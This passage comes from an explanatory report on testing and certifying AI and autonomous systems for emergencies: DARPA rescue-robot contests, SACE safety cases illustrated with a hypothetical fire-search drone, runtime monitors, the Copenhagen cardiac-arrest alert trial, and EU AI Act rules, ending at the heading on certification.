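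Because this lane uses real medics, it can test the practical effect of a false alarm, which the first gate only penalizes with lost points at a rate DARPA chose. Here, a false alarm sends a medic to an empty corner while a casualty's time runs out. The medics can also see whether the machines correctly assessed each casualty they reach. But three medics spending one minute on each of 54 casualties would need 18 minutes, and they would still miss anyone the machines had failed to find.

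DARPA gave teams 15 extra points if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario, a rule that would suit a certifier badly. If the rest of the score runs from 0 to 100, the bonus equals the reward for perfect evacuation priorities. A machine that keeps handing control to a person because it can't interpret the scene is taking a sensible minimum-risk action, but its team could lose the bonus. DARPA has good reason to encourage autonomy in a research contest, but a certifier would want to know whether each handover was justified.

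DARPA awarded the grand prize of $1.5 million to RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, for saving the most lives in the lane with medics. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. The runner-up, DART, won $500,000. DART did better in the separate gates, winning the first three, while RoboScout won only the one for vital signs. UAS-DTU, a self-funded team, won the prize for overall performance across the gates without winning any single gate. DARPA's announcement does not give scores, so the margins could have been tiny.

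The result suggests that strong components do not guarantee the best combined system. But it comes from a single contest, and DART's second place in the medic lane is some evidence that the gates measure useful skills.

### Clean statistics or realistic scenes

An earlier DARPA contest for disaster robots faced the same choice. Its robots first climbed a ladder, cut a hole in a wall and opened valves as separate tasks, and DARPA planned to combine the tasks into one mission for the final. DARPA's Gill Pratt described this as moving from "an engineer's test to an authentic test", according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

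Realistic tests are hard to repeat many times. Each team had three scored runs in 2024 and two in 2025. Even if a team had passed all three of its 2024 runs, however a certifier defined passing, that would only show a reliability of at least about 58% at 80% confidence, because 0.58³ is about 0.2. The runs also took place on different courses, so they were not strictly repetitions.

It is tempting to count casualties instead of runs, since 54 casualties look like 54 trials. But they share the same smoke, light and radio link, and whatever hides one person in a basement probably hides the others there too. Survey statisticians adjust for this with a standard formula:

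**effective number of trials = casualties ÷ (1 + (casualties − 1) × correlation)**

The correlation is 0 if success with one casualty is unrelated to success with another, and 1 if the machine always succeeds or fails with all of them together. At a fairly low correlation of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, the 54 casualties count as 54 ÷ 6.3, or about nine independent trials. Finding all 54 would then be roughly as strong statistically as nine clean laps of the driving test, and the result would apply only to one market after one tornado.

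The 2024 scores show how much results can vary between scenes. That year DARPA also ran a virtual competition, in which software assessed avatars with injuries that nobody can reproduce on a physical course. Three teams that entered both had these results:

| Team | Three physical runs | Six virtual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Robotics | 77, 52, 91 | 359 to 377 |
| Engineering Dynamics | 0, 62, 0 | 316 to 345 |
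| UAS-DTU | 13, 54, 27 | 89 to 117 |

The virtual and physical competitions used different scoring scales, so only the spread of scores is comparable. Coordinated Robotics' best score was 5% above its worst in the virtual competition and 75% above its worst on the physical courses. Engineering Dynamics scored steadily in the virtual competition and came third of seven. It scored zero in two of its three physical runs and beat every other team in the remaining one. A simulator never has a flat battery or a lost radio signal, so some of the zeros may come from broken equipment rather than a misread scene. A certifier would need to know the cause of each zero, because the two problems have different remedies.

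DARPA's way of combining the runs also hides some of the variation. For ten of the eleven teams, the overall 2024 score equals the average of the best two runs, so RoboScout's weakest run, a 37, did not count against it. That is fair in a contest where one loose cable can ruin months of work, but someone deciding whether to send the machine into a real disaster would probably look at the worst run first.

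In 2025 the teams' rankings changed from one course to another. DART won "C130 Attack" by a wide margin but came fourth in "Night Ambush". UAS-DTU came sixth in "C130 Attack" but second in "Night Ambush", one point behind the winner. A buyer who had seen only one course could have picked a machine that did poorly on the other.

A sensible programme would use both kinds of test. Small repeated tests can rule out, with known confidence, a machine that can't climb stairs or find a casualty lying in the open. Realistic scenes can then show how the parts fail together, though with too few runs to state a failure rate. The separate gates in DARPA's final partly follow this approach, but fifteen minutes of searching is still one scene. Repeating it with the casualties in new places and different smoke would give better statistics, but would need more staff and more days.

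### Whether scores predict performance at real disasters

Combined scores from several scenes are steadier than scores from single runs. DART, RoboScout and Coordinated Robotics took the top three places in both 2024 and 2025, and DART and RoboScout took the top two in the final. A team that does well across varied courses therefore has a good chance of doing well on the next course DARPA designs. Some of that stability may come from familiarity with the contest, because DARPA commits in its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) to releasing draft rules at least nine months before each event.

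Researchers could directly check whether test scores predict performance in real disasters by taking robots that rescuers had used at collapses and crashes, and comparing their earlier scores with how many people they found. We know of no such comparison for either the NIST tests or the DARPA courses. NIST's validation exercises take place at training sites, and all three DARPA events were held at training sites too.

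Such evidence will accumulate slowly, because disasters are rare and rescuers have more urgent work than running experiments. But rescuers eventually learn where the casualties were and how badly they were hurt. A fire service that saved its robots' reports could compare them with hospital and recovery records weeks later, and count the people the robots missed as well as those they found.

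## A safety case built on the operating context

NIST's and DARPA's tests can show that a rescue robot does well in scenes like those its testers built, but they can't show what it will do in a place nobody planned for. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) makes safety in such places a separate claim, which the developer has to support with evidence before the machine goes into service. The guidance, from the University of York, divides the work into eight stages and gives a template for the part of the safety case that each stage supports. Version 1.1, of July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage, and most of the rest dates from 2022.

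### Why the top claim splits in two

A SACE safety case starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two narrower claims support this: that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, and that it remains safe outside that context. The defined operating context is a written description of what the system does by itself, its operational domain, and the scenarios it may meet there.

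The guidance justifies the split by noting that a system can leave its context on purpose, when a person takes the controls, or by accident. The split also changes the developer's incentives. Most test results come from inside the domain, and under a single claim, a large number of them could obscure the lack of any evidence about what happens outside. A developer could also make a single claim easier to support by narrowing the domain, for example by limiting a search drone to light smoke. With two claims, narrowing the domain makes the first easier to support but the second harder, because the drone will be outside its domain more often.

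### Stage 1: describing the context

The invented drone from earlier searches burning apartment blocks and marks human figures as trapped people or firefighters. Its developer first defines its *autonomous capabilities*, the things it does without a person. The drone explores rooms, maps them and marks figures, but it doesn't open doors or choose which crew to send. The guidance has a similar example, an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load it safely.

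The next step is to define the operational domain, where it is hard to choose the level of detail. An office robot's domain might list "walls" and "doors", but a laser scanner may not detect translucent ones, so Hawkins and colleagues want the domain to specify their material too.

Suppose the drone steers with a laser scanner as well as its cameras. If an apartment has a glass partition, the laser beam may pass through it, and the drone's map would then show an opening. Ordinary glass also blocks the infrared radiation that a thermal camera detects, so the camera would not show a resident behind the partition. A firefighter's reflection in the glass might also look like a person in the next room. A domain that lists only "walls" would leave out all three problems.

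Too much detail multiplies the combinations to analyse. A workable rule is to divide an element when the difference changes what the sensors detect or what the system should do. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the guidance divides "people" into adults and children. The drone's developer should probably do the same, since a small child's thermal image is much smaller than an adult's. The developer can leave out details such as the pattern of the wallpaper.

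The developer then lists the scenarios the drone may meet inside the domain. The list will be incomplete, as Hawkins and colleagues accept, and any scenario it omits gets no hazard analysis or safeguard.

All three parts need checking. Reviewers confirm that the domain has the right scope and detail. The developer has to show that the drone can use each capability safely everywhere in the domain, not just in an average apartment. People with different kinds of experience review the scenarios, perhaps using simulations, and the developer can compare the scenarios with field recordings. If helmet-camera footage from 200 fires showed 14 trapped residents in reflective jackets, and no scenario included such a resident, the developer would need to add one that did.

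### How SACE describes a hazard

A *hazardous scenario* in SACE has three parts:

**operating scenario + state of the environment + decision**

For example, the drone is searching a corridor where a resident in a reflective jacket is trapped, and it sends no alert. The description has to include the drone's decision because sending no alert is correct in an empty corridor.

To find such combinations, analysts take each decision the system makes and tabulate what is really there, what the system's internal picture shows (its "belief state"), and each option open to it. In the guidance's example, a robot comes to an object in its path. If it drives on, it hits the object, whether its internal picture shows the object or a clear path. Detecting something that isn't there can also cause harm. For example, a car that stops at a roundabout for a nonexistent cyclist may be hit from behind.

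Analysts use the drone's belief state to find the hazard, but they leave it out of the final description because a wrong belief is only one possible cause. An alert might fail to arrive because the drone's model labels the resident a firefighter, its camera points the wrong way, or the radio drops the message. A requirement that an alert arrive for every trapped resident covers all three causes, whereas a requirement for an accurate model covers only the first.

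### Stage 7: leaving the context

Stage 7 supports the claim about safety outside the context. The guidance lists six ways a system can end up acting autonomously there. Conditions may change without warning, as when a car meets a flash flood. The system may fail to recognise the boundary, or recognise it too late. The boundary may be vague, like the point at which sleet becomes snow for a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. The system may recognise the boundary but find nobody to take over, or take too long to stop acting autonomously.

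The developer first describes what lies outside the domain and works out which situations there could cause harm. This description can cover only what somebody has imagined, as Hawkins and colleagues admit. For the search drone, it might include a basement full of solvent drums and a collapsed staircase. The guidance mentions a drone blown out to sea by strong winds, where landing, usually a sensible fallback, would put it in the water.

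The system must then recognise the boundary while it is working. Its sensors often can't measure the relevant condition directly, so the guidance allows substitutes. A car whose domain excludes very heavy rain can use the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers, provided the fastest wiper setting starts below the rainfall limit. (For a language-model agent, the boundary may be the edge of a test network.)

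The drone also needs a safety margin, because sensors lag and machines take time to react:

**working limit = stated limit − rate of change × (sensor delay + reaction time)**

Suppose the domain allows air up to 60°C, the air gets 2°C hotter each second as the drone flies towards the fire, its thermometer lags by 4 seconds, and the drone takes 1 second to stop. The drone then has to react when its thermometer reads 60 − 2 × (4 + 1) = 50°C. If the fire is steady, flying at half the speed halves the rate at which the air heats up and raises this working limit to 55°C, so a slower drone could search more of the building.

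If the reading wavers around 50°C, the drone could switch in and out of its fallback every few seconds. The usual fix is *hysteresis*, which means the drone treats itself as outside its domain until the reading is clearly back in range, for instance below 45°C for 30 seconds.

Developers have to consider the system approaching and crossing the boundary, in both directions. In each of these four cases, the system may recognize the situation too early, too late, falsely or not at all, or it may hold that recognition for too short or too long a time. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so the guidance suggests adding simulation and analysis. The table shows some boundaries for the drone, with invented limits.

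| Domain element | Boundary signal | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of at least 3 metres | Laser scanner gets no returns from beyond 4 metres | Slow down, then go back to the last clear room |
| Air up to 60°C | Thermometer reads 50°C | Retreat along the entry route |
| No glass partitions | Laser and ultrasonic sensors disagree about a distance | Stop, and report the room as not searched |
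| Radio contact with the commander | No reply for 5 seconds | Return to the last place with a signal |
| Only residents and firefighters present | No direct measurement; a runtime monitor flags unfamiliar figures | Send the picture as "unidentified", without a label |

Moves into and out of the operating domain need their own analysis. A system is either inside or outside its domain, and either acting autonomously or not, which gives four states. Leaving the domain while still acting autonomously increases the risk. A system should never start acting autonomously outside its domain, so if it does, its detection or processing is faulty. Handing over to a person is safe only if the person is ready. The guidance describes a ship that navigates by itself in wide channels and hands control to the crew whenever the channel narrows, which may happen many times on one voyage.

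Once a system is outside its operating context, it needs a *minimum-risk strategy*, a plan for choosing among its fallback actions. Often the best plan is to return to that context, as when an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep rises again. A car in extreme weather can't do this, because it can't change the weather. Satellites fall back on "safe modes", in which they turn their solar panels to the sun, point an antenna at the ground and wait for commands.

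The drone has no option that is always safe. Its entry route may now be on fire, hovering drains the battery, and if it lands on a dark staircase, a firefighter may trip over it. One possible fallback is to retreat along the entry route if the air there is cooler, otherwise to shelter in the coolest room on its map, and to land only away from doors and stairs. The drone should choose using its thermometer and stored map rather than the model that marks figures, because a fallback that relies on a mistaken reading can itself cause harm, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre did. It also has to report which rooms it did not search, or the commander may assume that a floor without alerts is empty.

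Handing over to a pilot takes time. The guidance cites experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking control. If the drone hovers in 50°C air that is warming by half a degree a second, the air reaches 60°C in 20 seconds, so the drone should retreat before handing over. Pilots who rarely take over also lose practice, and they may misunderstand what the drone is doing and override it when it is behaving correctly.

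The choice of strategy also depends on how much risk people will accept. Engineers usually make that judgement, while residents and fire crews bear the risk, so Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to document and communicate the basis for the judgement.

Finally, the developer has to show that the drone follows the strategy. Testers could fill a training building with artificial smoke and hot air, send the drone across each boundary, and block its entry route in some runs. By the rule of three, 60 independent crossings without a failure would put the failure rate below about 5% with 95% confidence, for crossings like those in the test.

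### How a monitor detects unfamiliar input

The drone can't use a thermometer to detect that a figure is neither a resident nor a firefighter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for this kind of problem. *Out-of-distribution detection* identifies inputs that differ from a model's training data. In one common method, developers train a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures. The network learns to rebuild familiar pictures well, so a large difference between a picture and its rebuilt version suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. The monitor raises a flag if the difference exceeds a threshold.

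*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler monitor used in a runway-detection experiment. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It flags an image if any of these values is among the most extreme in the training data, such as the outermost 1%. If each check flags 1% of ordinary images and the four checks are independent, the monitor will flag about 4% of them. A drone that checks one image a second would get a false flag about every 25 seconds. It would probably have to wait for several flags in a row before retreating, which would delay its response to real danger.

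Dario and colleagues distinguish this monitor from two others. One compares measured conditions with the stated domain, as the drone's thermometer does. The other checks the model's internal signals or its output for signs of error. Familiar images can lie outside the domain. Only about 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the dataset they used matched the domain they had set for landing. The team removed the rest before training. A monitor trained on the full set could have accepted those images as familiar.

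### Why unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe". The training data contain many figures in reflective jackets, so the monitor does not flag the trapped resident wearing one, and no crew comes. The review also finds that detectors have more trouble with inputs like this, which look like the training data but mean something different. An unfamiliar input, on the other hand, can be harmless, as when a drone flies past a heated aquarium for the first time.

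Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that developers should judge monitors by whether they discard wrong predictions. They found that comparing how well monitors detect unfamiliar input does not reveal which one is best at catching errors. Their test is closer to what a fire service needs, but a correct prediction can still be made in a dangerous context. The drone may correctly label a firefighter standing under a ceiling that is about to fall.

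A monitor can also combine the model's uncertainty with measurements of its surroundings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. The method starts from the hazards, works back to conditions that could cause them, such as fog or poor light, and uses live measurements of these conditions to estimate how far to trust the obstacle detector. The drone's monitor could similarly give the same confidence score less weight in thick smoke. This should help with errors caused by smoke, but it would not help with the jacket in clear air.

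### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts usually define the operational domain early in development, which is difficult when conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recordings instead. Their method treats each recorded combination of conditions as a point whose influence fades with distance. A new combination scores between 0 and 1 depending on how close it is to the recorded points, and counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Because the score falls gradually, a runtime monitor can warn before the system reaches the boundary.

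Suppose the drone has flown in cool, thick smoke and in hot, clear air, but never in hot, thick smoke. A domain defined only by a maximum temperature and a maximum smoke density would include that untested combination. The data-driven method would exclude it if it were far enough from the recorded points.

The German Aerospace Center team tested the method on two parts of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. The intended domain of each part was already known. More than 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But at the threshold the team calibrated, the method accepted only 59% of the test points inside the domain for one part and 46% for the other, because the recordings had not covered large areas of the domain. A drone with a domain like this would rarely treat unrecorded conditions as normal, but it would turn back from many rooms it could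 have searched.

Christensen and colleagues also caution that the derived domain reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If the fire service recorded many flights through steam in which the drone mistook residents for firefighters, the domain would still include steam.

Simulations that record success and failure can address part of this problem, but can also produce strange boundaries. In one example from Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, the rules exclude a car travelling at 50 km/h in dry weather from its domain but, taken literally, include one travelling at 60 km/h. Higher speed does not make parking safer, so the rule may reflect which simulations the team happened to run. An engineer should be able to give a physical reason for each boundary before relying on it.

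### What SACE leaves to others

The SACE activities end when the system goes into service. A separate process has to handle later changes, including the drone's monthly retraining, and would have to detect it if the fire service bought uniforms without reflective strips.

SACE also covers only one system at a time. It considers how that system interacts with others, but not the additional risks of several systems working together. For example, two search drones could each follow their minimum-risk strategy correctly and still collide in a doorway.

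SACE takes the acceptance criteria as given, so someone else also has to decide what "sufficiently safe" means. The guidance describes a British consultation that asked whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. None of the three options won a majority. A fire service would similarly have to decide how many missed residents it would accept in return for a faster search.

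### The objection that the conclusion comes first

Critics object that starting from the claim that a system is safe, as SACE does, invites authors to collect support for a conclusion they have already chosen. Nancy Leveson is probably the best known of these critics, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), a paper by SACE's first author. Leveson also objects to safety cases that engineers write after finishing the design, too late to influence it, and to those that are merely paperwork.

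The loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports these criticisms. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had "missed the key dangers" and was virtually worthless as a safety tool. But he also concluded that preparing the safety case with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the assumption that developers produce safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that the criticism about the risk of confirmation bias is credible.

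Hawkins therefore has developers look for reasons to doubt each part of the argument as they write it. For each doubt, they can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, provide evidence that the disputed point is reliable, require operators to take precautions, or monitor for the problem while the system is in use. In his insulin pump example, the developers list low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards. Experience with earlier pumps shows that patients can also be allergic to the materials. This is evidence against the claim that the list is complete, so the developers add allergic reactions as a fourth hazard and have to argue that they have dealt with it.

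For the drone, one claim might be that turning back at a reading of 50°C keeps it below 60°C. But soot on the thermometer might slow its response. If the delay rose from 4 seconds to 8, the air would be at 66°C when the thermometer read 50°C, and at 68°C by the time the drone stopped. The developer could measure the delay after a series of smoky flights, add a second thermometer, or require crews to clean the thermometer after each fire.

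Safety engineers call such doubts *defeaters*. Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for a systematic search for them and includes "countercases", which are arguments against the safety case. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), the framework also requires someone to explicitly accept any doubts that remain. That paper describes another approach, which counts the doubts the developer has resolved. Resolving nine out of ten does not justify 90% confidence, because the tenth may matter most. A developer can also improve the count by adding trivial doubts and resolving them.

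Recording doubts does not remove the bias if the same people choose both the conclusion and the doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters can suffer from confirmation bias. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) report that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standards for documenting them, and they propose a standard record for each one. Such a record would make doubts easier to review, but it would still omit any that nobody wanted to raise. The independent review in Hawkins's method may help bring those out.

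AI tools can now draft a safety case's argument, the doubts about it and the answers to those doubts. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that documents produced this way may look coherent without anyone understanding the system. They propose testing whether the person who approves a system can explain it, predict its behaviour and challenge the argument for it. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

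An assessor can also check whether the recorded doubts led to changes in the machine. If the drone's file contains 200 doubts and the developer has rebutted them all, the developer may have looked mainly for doubts it could answer. It was more probably looking for faults if some of the doubts led to a second thermometer, a lower flying speed or a smaller operating domain.

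## AI that listens to emergency calls, and the EU rules for it

A safety case for a tool that advises people has to cover what those people do with the advice. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran a randomised trial of software that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts did not significantly increase the number they recognised. EU law now classes such software as high-risk and, in most cases, leaves its maker to certify it.

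### The Copenhagen trial

When somebody's heart stops, the caller is often the only person who can start chest compressions before an ambulance arrives. The dispatcher has to recognize the cardiac arrest from the caller's description and then talk the caller through CPR.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second, using everything said in the call so far. When the estimate passed a threshold, a prominent warning could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore the warning, but if they followed it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

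The model had already done well on recordings. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (2019) covers 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were about a cardiac arrest. The model took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest and the dispatchers took 54, according to the summary *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls*. The table compares the error rates on those recordings and on live calls during the trial.

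| Error | Recordings from 2014 | Live calls, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the model missed | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| Arrests the dispatchers missed | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Other calls the model flagged as arrests | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Other calls the dispatchers took for arrests | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The model was about as accurate on live calls as on the recordings. The investigators expected the alerts to make recognition of cardiac arrest more frequent and faster, according to the trial's registration in Veeva's *Machine learning assisted recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*.

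To find out, the researchers had a computer decide at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert for each of 5,242 calls that the model had flagged. They then excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which somebody had started CPR before phoning, which left 654 cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't.

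Chance could easily produce a difference of 2.6 percentage points. By a standard calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so anything they learned from the alerts would have helped the comparison group too. But recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average with or without the alert, and dispatchers gave CPR instructions only slightly more often with it (65% of calls against 62%).

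### From an accurate model to a better team

On the recordings, the model found 11.6 more arrests in every 100 than the dispatchers had. How many more a dispatcher finds with the model's help is a different quantity, which depends on four shares:

**extra arrests recognised = calls processed × arrests flagged × flagged arrests the dispatcher would miss × misses the alert corrects**

In Copenhagen the servers were too small to handle every call, so the software processed only 75% of them. It flagged 85% of the cardiac arrests in those calls. Dispatchers who saw no alert missed 9.5% of the flagged arrests. Dispatchers who saw one missed 6.9%, so the alerts seem to have corrected about 27% of the misses. Together, these figures give 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.095 × 0.27, or about 1.6 more arrests recognised in every 100. This estimate is rough because the trial excluded some calls and the alerts may not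 have corrected any misses.

The third share greatly reduced the benefit. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests but 90.5% of those the model flagged, so the model was mostly flagging arrests they would have recognised anyway. Dispatchers missed about 250 of the 1,110 arrests, and the model missed about 167. Since dispatchers missed roughly one in ten of the arrests the model flagged, they must have missed nearly all of those it didn't. Presumably the caller's words gave little sign of an arrest in many of these calls.

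Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference. Dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so the alerts could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 points, even if dispatchers had followed every one.

Dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests when a correct alert was on the screen. One likely reason is that about four in five alerts were false, because cardiac arrests are rare. Of the 2,581 alerts that dispatchers saw, only about 30, or one in 85, would have been for an arrest they would otherwise have missed. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the software also gave no explanation of its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training and that the model needed to produce fewer false alarms.

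If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across both groups, but they would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on full cardiac arrest responses, about 28 for each extra arrest. That is roughly three more a day, a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. A city with spare ambulances might well accept this, but one that regularly runs out of them might not.

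A service can measure the first three shares by running the software for some months without showing anyone its alerts, as Copenhagen did for half of its flagged calls. It can then count the cardiac arrests that the model flagged and the dispatchers missed. If there are very few, no amount of training will make the alerts useful. Only the fourth share requires a trial in which dispatchers see the alerts.

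### Language models and newer triage studies

The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) says in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the use of AI in emergency call centres is growing "exponentially". Evidence of how it affects callers has grown much more slowly, and no one appears to have run a second randomised trial of alerts like those tested in Copenhagen. Much of the recent research instead tests language models on triage in hospital emergency departments.

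*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) reports that earlier studies found agreement between language models and human raters ranging from 0.125 to 0.899 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital therefore can't infer much about one product from a study of another.

Kappa also does not show the direction of the errors. Undertriage, rating a patient as less urgent than they are, can delay treatment for a life-threatening illness. Overtriage takes staff away from sicker patients and crowds the department. A model that rates 10% of patients too low could have a similar kappa to one that rates 10% too high, but the first is likely to be far more dangerous. A certifier needs both error rates, preferably for each level of urgency.

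Test material has become more realistic, though not consistently. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested the three models on real triage conversations in South Korea. Lee, Jung and colleagues noted that most existing studies used simulated cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. But *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, October 2026) used invented conversations. Invented dialogues let researchers include rare emergencies on purpose, but they may leave out the way real patients ramble and contradict themselves. Tests on old records or invented patients also can't show whether a nurse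 would act on the model's advice.

Hospital results may not carry over to emergency calls either, because a dispatcher has only the caller's account and can't see the patient or take a pulse as a triage nurse can. *DispatchMAS* (2026), a paper on AI agents for emergency dispatch, lists ambiguous descriptions, linguistic diversity and distressed callers among the difficulties.

The Copenhagen article gives no separate error rates for accents, languages or background noise, and the trial was probably too small to provide precise ones. If a tenth of the 1,110 arrests had involved callers with a strong foreign accent, a measured sensitivity of 85% for that group would have had a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. For a group with 3% of the arrests, the margin would have been about 12 points. A provider trying to show that its software works equally well for smaller groups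 would have to pool calls from several cities or collect them for years.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

Annex III of the EU's 2024 AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(d) covers AI intended to evaluate or classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, fire or ambulance crews or set their priorities, or to triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that errors here can affect "very critical situations for the life and health of persons".

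The guidelines give the example of an assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker judge how severe it is. This assistant closely matches the Copenhagen software, and it is high-risk even though a person makes the decision. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. This distinction is questionable from a safety point of view, because a transcript that turns "he isn't breathing" into "he is breathing" could mislead a call-taker as badly as a wrong alert.

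In another example, the guidelines exempt a commander's display that combines data from drones, robots and crews to show where casualties are, on the grounds that it presents "existing and factual information" without ranking anybody. This would matter to the fire service with the search drone, because the drone relies on a model's guess when it marks a figure as a trapped person. A provider that treated such guesses as facts could claim the exemption and avoid having to show how often they are wrong.

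A system that raises an alarm without an emergency call falls under point 5(d) only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send crews. A gun detector that alerts school staff might therefore fall outside it.

The Commission published the guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026. They have no formal timetable for adoption and will not be binding even once adopted, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

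### What the AI Act requires

Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company or public body that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. For as long as the system is in use, the provider must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. Its data must represent the people and places the system will serve, so recordings from Copenhagen would be poor data for a system sold in Marseille.

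The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its intended purpose, and the instructions must state that level. The Act sets no number. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which the provider specifies. A test on recordings can demonstrate performance if that purpose is to flag calls that resemble a cardiac arrest, but if it is to help dispatchers recognise more arrests, the test must include dispatchers.

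Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. The call centre, as the *deployer*, must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. The Copenhagen dispatchers were free to override the software and sometimes did so when it was right. Article 14 doesn't mention the risk of ignoring correct alerts.

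After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance and report serious incidents, including deaths the system contributed to. False alarms are easy to count because the ambulance crew finds a patient whose heart is beating, but missed cardiac arrests are much harder to count. Blomberg and colleagues found them by linking calls to the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. A provider without access to such a registry could report very few misses in good faith, even if there were many.

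### Dates and technical standards

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the articles on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

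A system on the market before December 2027 doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. But software for emergency call centres is often intended for public authorities, and systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city could therefore install a call-screening system in 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two years before it had to comply.

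The standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements a provider can check. If the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law accurately, it can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then legally presumed to comply, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver the standards, but the Commission later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU.

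To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final formal vote on AI standards that do well in consultation, and to deal with comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the two bodies write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

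The first standard in the series, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management for providers in any sector and gives no guidance on what share of cardiac arrests their software may miss.

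### Who certifies the system

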